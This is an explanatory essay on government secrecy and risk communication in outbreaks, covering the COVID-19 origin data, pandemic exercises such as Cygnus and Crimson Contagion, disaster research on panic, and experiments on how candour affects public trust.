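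Investigators studying the disputed origin of COVID-19 have never had an admission or a map like those from Sverdlovsk. Nearly all the early evidence is in China. The two main hypotheses are that the virus passed to people from animals, perhaps at a Wuhan market, and that it escaped during research in the city. Whichever is correct, investigators have had trouble getting access to the evidence.

WHO first learned of the outbreak on December 31, 2019, when its staff found a notice on the Wuhan health commission's website. It asked for verification on January 1, and Chinese officials replied on January 3 that they had 44 patients with pneumonia of unknown cause. A joint team of Chinese and international scientists worked in Wuhan for four weeks in early 2021. Arab News' *WHO asks China for more data on respiratory illnesses outbreak* reported in late 2023 that no team had been able to return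 and that WHO's experts were sure Beijing had far more data.

| What investigators asked for | What they received |
|---|---|
| Raw records of the 174 earliest known patients | Summaries, according to Dominic Dwyer, a member of the 2021 team |
| Hundreds of virus sequences from early patients | Not supplied by June 2025 |
| More detail on the animals sold in Wuhan's markets | Not supplied by June 2025 |
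| Information on the work and biosafety of Wuhan's laboratories | Not supplied by June 2025 |
| Other governments' intelligence reports on the origin | Not supplied by June 2025 |

China says it has shared all its information and that investigators should now look in other countries. The last row shows that at least one other government is also withholding information.

WHO's Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens published its conclusions on the origin of SARS-CoV-2 on June 27, 2025. It judged that the weight of the available evidence suggested a spillover from animals, either directly from bats or through another species. It could neither investigate nor exclude a laboratory accident, because it had not received the information it needed. WHO Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus said all hypotheses must remain under consideration. One member of the group resigned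 that week, and three others asked to have their names taken off the report.

People on both sides of the dispute sometimes treat the withheld data as a clue. Two sets of data that outsiders eventually saw suggest that it is a poor one. In 2021 Jesse Bloom, the virologist who had commented on the Mount Sinai ferret bite, found that the NIH had removed some early virus sequences from its public database at the request of Wuhan researchers. He recovered some of them from cloud storage. They showed that the known early samples were incomplete but did not settle where the virus came from.

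The other set of genetic data came from swabs that Chinese scientists took at the Huanan market in Wuhan in early 2020. Scientists abroad noticed it in an international database in 2023, shortly before it disappeared from view. Some of the swabs that contained the virus also contained genetic material from raccoon dogs, which can catch it. Several scientists who analysed the data thought it favoured an animal origin, though it could not show that the animals were infected. Tedros said that China should have shared the data three years earlier.

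Chinese officials had motives for withholding evidence of either a laboratory leak or an origin at the market, since a badly regulated trade in wild animals would also embarrass them. If they had been hiding only evidence of a leak, they would have had good reason to publish the market data at once. A refusal to share data shows that a government prefers not to be examined, and readers can fit it to whichever origin they already favor.

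Delay also does more damage here than it did in Sverdlovsk, where gravestones still provided evidence 13 years later. Workers closed and disinfected the Huanan market on January 1, 2020, and the live animals were gone before anyone had tested them properly. That May, a Chinese health official confirmed that the government had told some laboratories to destroy early samples, for what he described as biosafety reasons. Even if Beijing completely changed its policy, it might no longer be possible to determine how the pandemic began.

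### Speaking before the tests are done

Officials who stay quiet can argue that early statements spread errors, and there is some evidence for this from Irkutsk. Patnaik (2026), in *Suspected Cases of Pneumonia in Russia*, wrote that WHO was asking about two deaths, when the official notice recorded one. WHO itself helped spread the report of a second sick employee. ABC News' *Mystery surrounds young worker's death at Russia lab studying severe diseases* (2026), an Associated Press story, traced that claim to two tabloids, one in Britain and one in Serbia, which had cited unspecified reports in Russia. Russia denied the claim.

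Rumours like this are sometimes wrong, and Russia can evidently answer questions about them when it chooses to. In spring 2025 reports spread that patients in Russia were coughing up blood from a mysterious virus. China Daily (2025) reported that WHO asked for data and that laboratory tests showed five patients in and around Moscow had *Mycoplasma* pneumonia, a common bacterial infection.

Most of the errors about Irkutsk, though, came from people guessing where official information was missing, not from careful official statements that proved wrong. Tsydenov's remark about plague came closest to such a statement, but he presented a suspicion as fact. Officials can avoid this by describing what they see and saying how sure they are.

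On May 2, 2026, Britain notified WHO of a cluster of severe respiratory illness among passengers on a Dutch-flagged cruise ship in the Atlantic, with two people dead and one critically ill. A laboratory confirmed a hantavirus that day, and on May 6 two laboratories identified it as Andes virus, according to a WHO briefing. By May 8 WHO was reporting eight cases, six confirmed and two probable. Britain did not have to withdraw its first notice, because the notice described symptoms without naming a disease.

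This case was easier for the government, because nobody suspected a British laboratory of causing the outbreak. It shows that a government can give early notice without false alarm, but not that it will do so when its own institute is under suspicion. Officials often expect such warnings to cause more panic than they do.

Rospotrebnadzor could have said on October 2 that a woman who worked with plague had died of severe pneumonia, that doctors didn't yet know why, and that her contacts would stay in isolation until the results were in. That would have stayed true even if all the tests were negative. Waiting for tests can excuse a few days of caution about the cause, but three weeks later the main results had long been in. If the doctors never found a cause, Rospotrebnadzor could publish the list of tests it ran and send stored tissue to a laboratory abroad, which WHO's offer of technical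 help would probably allow.

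## Warning the public about pandemic scenarios

Russian officials said little about the Irkutsk death while one of their own institutes was under suspicion. Governments also say little about pandemics when nobody has accused them of anything, usually because they think frank talk would do more harm than good. Evidence on whether they are right comes from three exercises in which officials or experts rehearsed a pandemic and then withheld or published the results, from disaster research, and from experiments on how candour affects trust.

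### The case for saying less

Fear of a disease can do more economic damage than the disease itself. SARS infected about 8,000 people in 2003 and killed fewer than 800, but economists estimated that it cost the world economy around $40 billion, largely because people stopped travelling and shopping. In 1994 doctors in the Indian city of Surat diagnosed pneumonic plague, and hundreds of thousands of people left within days. The outbreak killed fewer than 60 people, but other countries cancelled flights and refused Indian goods.

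Officials also worry that their early suspicions will turn into rumours. On December 30, 2019, the Wuhan doctor Li Wenliang warned his medical school classmates about seven patients in quarantine, and police later reprimanded him for spreading false information. According to The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page, The New York Times reported that the authorities had put secrecy and order ahead of "risking public alarm". Li had called the disease SARS, which was not quite right. Weeks later, China's supreme court published a commentary suggesting that people might have been better off if they had believed him.

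False alarms are a stronger argument for restraint. In 1976 American officials feared a repeat of the 1918 influenza and vaccinated more than 40 million people against a pandemic that never came. In 2009 British officials published a "reasonable worst case" of 65,000 deaths from swine flu. The disease killed 457 people in the country. People who remember such warnings may discount later ones. The economists Simmons and Sutter found in 2009 that American tornadoes killed more people in places with more false warnings, though a later survey in the southeastern states found little sign that false alarms made residents complacent.

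Early warnings are hard to justify with the evidence available at the time. An expert interviewed for KFF Health News' *Many US Health Experts Underestimated the Coronavirus Until It Was Too Late* asked what ordinary people would have done if told to close down the country "because of three or four cases".

The fear of giving attackers ideas matters least here. Pandemic plans seldom contain anything useful to attackers except a few specific weaknesses, such as a missing antidote, and officials can remove those details before publishing.

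### Exercise Cygnus

From October 18 to 20, 2016, more than 950 people from British ministries, health services, local emergency partnerships and six prisons rehearsed the seventh week of an influenza pandemic. In the scenario, up to half the population would be affected, 200,000 to 400,000 people would die, and no vaccine was available yet. Most participants worked from their usual offices by email and telephone, and the exercise centered on four simulated meetings of COBR, the government's crisis committee.

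Public Health England's *Annex B* (2020), the report on the exercise, concluded that Britain's plans, policies and capability were "not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". Some plans relied on organisations that no longer existed. Local services could not meet the demand for social care or for handling the dead. Local responders also doubted that the care system could cope with the NHS's proposal to free hospital beds by moving patients into care homes.

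Public Health England finished the report in July 2017, but the government kept it private. The UK government's *Annex A* (2020) explains only that the report "was not originally intended for publication". A former senior government source said more bluntly that "frankly it would terrify people", according to PoliticsHome's *Ministers were warned NHS would be stretched to ‘breaking point’ by pandemic*. The Guardian obtained a leaked copy, which BreakingNews.ie's *UK was insufficiently prepared for pandemic, secret document reveals* described in May 2020. The government released a redacted version on October 23, 2020, after legal action.

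In the report, Public Health England found that participants had relied on "unsubstantiated assumptions" about how the public would react to a severe pandemic, and recommended research on the question. Officials then withheld the report, apparently on another such assumption, that publishing it would terrify people. They also had some evidence against this, since no panic followed when England's chief medical officer, Sally Davies, said in a 2016 speech that the exercise had shown the country "could not cope with the excess bodies".

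Secrecy mainly affected people outside central government, since ministers knew the results and could have acted on them. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1* (2024), only eight of 42 local emergency partnerships took part in the exercise. The report's distribution list included all 42, but the Local Government Association, which represents councils, obtained a copy only through another body's lawsuit in 2020. The Royal College of Nursing and private care home providers could not learn from the report either. The association first heard in 2022 about Exercise Alice, a February 2016 rehearsal for a MERS outbreak. Its chief executive told the inquiry that knowing about issues such as quarantine "would have changed what we were doing in our local planning".

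Meanwhile, work inside government slowed. The ministerial committee that discussed Cygnus in February 2017 never met again. The board that officials created to fix the gaps did not meet for a year from November 2018. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, told the inquiry that the board's existence had reassured him. A nurses' union with a copy of the report would have had good reason to ask what the board was doing.

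Publishing the Cygnus report would not have fixed everything. The government says it accepted all 22 of the report's recommendations, and the exercise reportedly prompted the draft law that became the basis of Britain's emergency coronavirus legislation. The exercise also dealt only with influenza, and only after the virus had spread widely, so participants did not practise containing it. Care home managers who read the report in 2017 would have learned nothing about mass testing, but they would have learned that hospitals planned to send patients to care homes and that local responders doubted this would work. In spring 2020, English hospitals discharged about 25,000 people to care homes within a month, many of them untested.

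### Crimson Contagion

HHS, the US health department, ran a series of exercises called Crimson Contagion from January to August 2019. In the scenario, air travellers spread a new influenza virus from China, and US doctors first detected it in Chicago. By the time WHO declared a pandemic 47 days later, forecasters expected 110 million Americans to fall ill and 586,000 to die, according to a New York Times story quoted in Political Wire's *Government Exercise Warned of Pandemic Last Year* (2020). The last exercise took four days and involved 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals.

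According to HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020), the department was supposed to lead the response but had no mechanism for giving tasks to other departments. It would need more than $10 billion at once, mainly for vaccines and other medical supplies. By comparison, Congress provided $5.4 billion in emergency money for the whole response to Ebola in 2014, according to Pulse Uganda's *Before Virus Outbreak, a Cascade of Warnings Went Unheeded*. According to the HHS report, American factories also could not make enough masks, needles or vaccines, and states closed schools at different times, which confused participants.

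The exercise was not secret. City of Chicago (2019) slides for a health board meeting that September gave its dates and named the virus. But HHS restricted the findings, with instructions to share the report only on a "need-to-know basis" and to lock it away when not in use.

The New York Times described a draft of the report on March 19, 2020, eight days after WHO called COVID-19 a pandemic. That same day, President Donald Trump told the journalist Bob Woodward that he liked playing the virus down because "I don't want to create a panic", a remark that became public in September. HHS released the 73-page report without redactions that month in response to a FOIA request. The department evidently saw nothing in it that needed protection, although the shortage of masks was widely known by then.

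This secrecy probably did less harm than the secrecy over Cygnus. The draft dated from October 2019, too late for anyone to build a mask factory before the virus arrived. If it had been public, hospitals could have ordered supplies early and members of Congress could have asked about the money. But the administration had the findings and took little action on many of them, according to Times reporting summarised by HuffPost. A few months of public pressure might not have changed that.

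### Event 201

On October 18, 2019, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security held a three-and-a-half-hour exercise called Event 201 with the World Economic Forum and the Gates Foundation. Fifteen leaders from business, government and public health, including the head of China's disease control agency, discussed how to respond to a fictional coronavirus that killed 65 million people. According to the centre's *Event 201* page, nearly 130 guests watched at a New York hotel, and anyone could watch a livestream.

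Within weeks of the exercise, a real coronavirus appeared in Wuhan. By January 24, 2020, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security was receiving questions about whether it had predicted the outbreak. In its *Statement about nCoV and our pandemic exercise* (2020), the centre replied that it had explicitly told its audience the scenario was not a prediction, and that the inputs it used to model the invented virus's impact differed from those for the real virus. That August, the widely shared film *Plandemic: Indoctornation* still presented the exercise as evidence of a plot.

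Openness therefore had a drawback, but secrecy would not have avoided it. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who later became US health secretary, put Event 201 and Crimson Contagion together in a chapter of a 2021 book that portrayed such exercises as sinister. People who are suspicious of a private exercise have little to check their suspicions against, whereas anyone could watch the recording of Event 201 to see what the participants had said. If Event 201 had been secret and had leaked in March 2020, the centre would have found it much harder to explain.

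The organisers published recommendations, but governments had about ten weeks to act on them before the first reports from Wuhan, so it is impossible to tell whether the open format helped.

### Britain's new rule on exercises

Britain has since moved towards publishing the findings of its emergency exercises. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended that governments publish a report within three months of every civil emergency exercise, unless national security prevents it, and also publish a plan of action. A minister told the House of Lords that the government had promised to hold one major national exercise a year and publish the findings annually, according to Westminster Brief's *Exercise Pegasus 2025*.

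Exercise Pegasus, the first test of that promise, concerned an enterovirus from a fictional island. Its three main days were in September and October 2025, with a recovery phase to follow in 2026 (Parallel Parliament, 2025). About 6,000 professionals took part in each phase. The organisers also ran 16 focus groups and four surveys involving 2,000 members of the public, which helps to replace the assumptions that Public Health England had criticised. Some early findings went into the UK government's *Pandemic preparedness strategy*, which schedules the full report for winter 2026. That is more than a year after the main exercise days, when most of the lessons were presumably clear. Councils could have used a short report on each phase much sooner.

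### Whether people panic

Disaster researchers use the word "panic" for something narrower than fear. Enrico Quarantelli, who helped found the Disaster Research Center at Ohio State University in 1963, used it to mean flight in which people think only of themselves. He and his colleagues interviewed survivors of fires, explosions and tornadoes over several decades and found that panic of this kind was rare. Survivors mostly looked for their relatives and helped strangers, and many were too slow to leave. Panic was most likely when people believed they might be trapped and the only way out was closing.

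Much of this evidence comes from visible disasters that last minutes or hours. An epidemic is slower and invisible, and the danger may come from a neighbour. The flight from Surat is probably the best counterexample, though leaving a city that had plague and too few antibiotics was not obviously irrational. On March 7, 2020, Italian newspapers published a leaked draft of a decree closing off Lombardy, and people in Milan rushed for trains to the south. This supports keeping the exact timing of a restriction secret for a few hours, but not concealing the danger, which Italians already knew about.

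Panic buying is also less extreme than it looks. Economists who studied British households' purchases in early 2020 found that the shortages came mainly from many households buying slightly more than usual, and much less from a few people hoarding. Each household behaved fairly sensibly, but the shelves still emptied. Officials could plausibly reduce such shortages by telling people weeks earlier to buy one extra packet at a time.

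In *Elites and Panic* (2008), the risk and disaster researchers Lee Clarke and Caron Chess argued that people in authority fear panic in others, sometimes cause it, and sometimes panic themselves. They drew partly on their research into the 2001 anthrax attacks. The response to Hurricane Katrina, which struck New Orleans in August 2005, is a clear example of the harm that fear of public panic can do. Two days after the storm, the mayor ordered most of the city's police to stop rescuing people and go after looters, partly because of reports of violence that later proved false or exaggerated.

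The idea of elite panic is easy to misuse because a critic can apply it to any cautious official. It fits best when officials fear how the public will react and act on that fear without checking whether it is justified. NASA did this when it withheld its survey of pilots, partly to protect confidence in airlines.

The American response in February 2020 may be another case. An official at the CDC warned publicly that the virus could severely disrupt daily life, share prices fell, and the president was furious. *He Could Have Seen What Was Coming*, by Lipton, Sanger and colleagues at the New York Times (2020), reports that he took about three more weeks to recommend strict social distancing, while the White House task force tried to avoid alarming messages. The warning cost investors money that week, but American shares went on to lose about a third of their value by late March. Most of that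 loss would have come without the warning, and the silence used up time in which the government could have acted.

### What candour does to trust

Even if people rarely panic, frankness could make them less cooperative. Petersen and colleagues tested this in experiments on more than 13,000 Americans and Danes, published in *PNAS* in 2021. Participants read descriptions of a COVID-19 vaccine that either gave specific facts, favourable or unfavourable, or were vague and reassuring. They reported whether they would accept the vaccine, how much they trusted the health authorities and whether they believed conspiracy theories.

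In one survey experiment, specific bad news about a vaccine made people less willing to take it but increased their trust in the authorities. Vague reassurance did not increase acceptance, and it lowered trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories. Leaving out a vaccine's drawbacks may therefore help officials get more people vaccinated soon, but disclosing them may build trust that officials will need in the next outbreak. The experiment surveyed people immediately after one message, so it can't show how long the trust lasts or whether it changes what people do.

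Admitting uncertainty seems to do little damage to trust. Van der Bles and colleagues tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people in total, including one on the BBC News website, and published the results in *PNAS* in 2020. They gave some readers a bare figure on a subject such as immigration or global warming, and gave others the same kind of figure with its uncertainty stated. Readers noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly. Most of the fall came when the uncertainty was expressed in words, such as a remark that the true number could be higher or lower, while a numerical range had little effect.

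Early in an outbreak, an honest range for deaths may be far wider than the margin around an unemployment figure, and readers could react differently to a range as wide as 500 to 50,000. Publishing only the upper figure is riskier, though, as the 2009 projection of 65,000 deaths showed.

In 2022, Batteux and colleagues reported an experiment in which 328 British adults read an announcement that presented a vaccine's effectiveness as either certain or uncertain, then read information that contradicted it. Trust in the government fell further among those who had read the certain version. The sample was small, but the result fits the common experience that a mistaken claim annoys people more when it was made with confidence.

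More recent British evidence concerns general attitudes to emergencies. A survey of 10,000 people for the Cabinet Office in 2025 found that 19% thought central government was ready for a major emergency and 14% thought their council was. CIR Magazine's *Editor's comment* reports that many mentioned the slow and poorly communicated response to COVID-19. Coussins, who chairs a House of Lords committee on national resilience, cites survey evidence that most adults expect more emergencies in the next decade but feel barely prepared or informed. People who already expect emergencies are unlikely to be shocked when a minister warns of one.

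In *Are we ready?* (2026), the House of Lords National Resilience Committee asks the government to stop being "squeamish" about describing threats. It concludes that people would probably respond to honesty with trust and reassurance, "not fear and alarm". The experiments support the claim about trust, but they don't show that frank warnings leave people calm. A warning that worries nobody probably won't make anyone prepare.

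### Rules for speaking in an outbreak

WHO published its outbreak communication guidelines in 2005, after SARS. Much other influential advice comes from Peter Sandman, an American risk communication consultant who often worked with the psychiatrist Jody Lanard. Sandman holds that people respond less to the size of a hazard than to "outrage", meaning how unfair, unfamiliar or uncontrollable the hazard feels. He also holds that reassurance from officials often increases outrage.

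| Rule | Source | Strongest objection |
|---|---|---|
| Announce early, before all the facts are in | WHO | Other countries may punish the one that speaks first |
| Be transparent | WHO | Some true details do harm, such as a patient's name |
| Build trust | WHO | Institutions may protect their reputation by hiding mistakes |
| Find out what the public thinks | WHO | The loudest people may be unrepresentative, and there may be no time |
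| Plan communication in advance | WHO | Writing plans can become a substitute for preparing |
| Don't over-reassure, and if in doubt lean towards alarm | Sandman | Repeated false alarms may make people stop listening |
| Admit what you don't know | Sandman | People may take it as incompetence, or as a sign that there is no danger |
| Give people something to do | Sandman | Officials may recommend useless precautions |

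The most serious objection to early announcement is that other countries may penalise the country that makes it, and transparency about the science does not answer this. In November 2021 South African scientists quickly reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus. Within two days Britain, the United States and others had restricted travel from southern Africa, although the variant was already spreading elsewhere. The next government to find a new variant will remember this. Early announcement is still better for the world, but for governments to keep doing it, other countries would have to stop penalising it, which press offices cannot arrange.

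The objection to Sandman's advice on alarm is partly about wording. In 1976 the US health secretary wrote in a memo that the virus would kill a million Americans that year. He could have written that it might do so or might disappear, and that the government was buying vaccine as a precaution. People who hear that version have less reason to feel deceived if no pandemic follows. Officials would still have to accept some ridicule for precautions that turned out to be unnecessary.

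American advice on masks in early 2020 broke several of the rules. On February 29 the surgeon general urged the public to stop buying masks, saying that they were "NOT effective" in protecting ordinary people and that health workers needed them. Readers could see that these two reasons were hard to reconcile. In April the CDC began recommending cloth face coverings. Officials could have told people that masks might help, that hospitals were running short, and that the public should leave medical masks to health workers for now. That would have risked some hoarding, but people were already hoarding masks.

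WHO's advice to listen to the public deserves more attention. A survey of almost 72,000 people in 68 countries, published in 2025, found fairly high trust in scientists, but only 42% thought scientists pay attention to other people's views.

### Scenarios as a substitute for evidence

Some scientists object to the scenarios themselves. The virologist Rasmussen (2026), in *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn’t Throw Bioweapons*, calls the word "scenarios" a euphemism for "speculative historical fiction about pathogens". In her experience, people usually turn to scenarios when they have no evidence for their claims. Most of the article is a parody that retells AI companies' security failures as virus leaks. She is annoyed that outsiders imagine virology laboratories as reckless when these laboratories work under several layers of regulation.

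Psychological research gives her complaint some support. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked other forecasters for the chance that this would happen and the Soviet Union would also invade Poland. The second group's estimate was more than three times as high, although two events can't be more likely together than one of them alone. Added detail makes a story easier to believe even though it makes the story less likely to come true. Somebody who reads a vivid account of an escaped virus may therefore raise their estimate of the risk without learning anything about how often viruses escape.

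The complaint that scenarios are speculative applies to some uses more than others. Exercise Cygnus showed that plans were out of date and that social care would be overwhelmed, and those findings hold even if the imagined influenza is unlikely. But an advocate who uses an invented laboratory leak to argue for banning an experiment needs evidence that such leaks are reasonably likely, which the scenario can't provide. Accident records could provide it, so virologists who dislike speculation have a reason to want those records published.

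Scenarios can also mislead the people who run them. Britain rehearsed influenza so thoroughly that it had no plan for stopping a new virus early, and the UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that officials rarely asked "what if" questions about anything else. The inquiry wanted planners to work through outbreaks of differing severity and the possible responses to each. Organisers who publish a scenario could similarly state how likely they think it is, what they based the numbers on and which findings would still hold if the numbers were wrong. Event 201's disclaimer covered only part of this. It told viewers that the scenario was not a prediction, but many wanted to know why the organisers had chosen a coronavirus.
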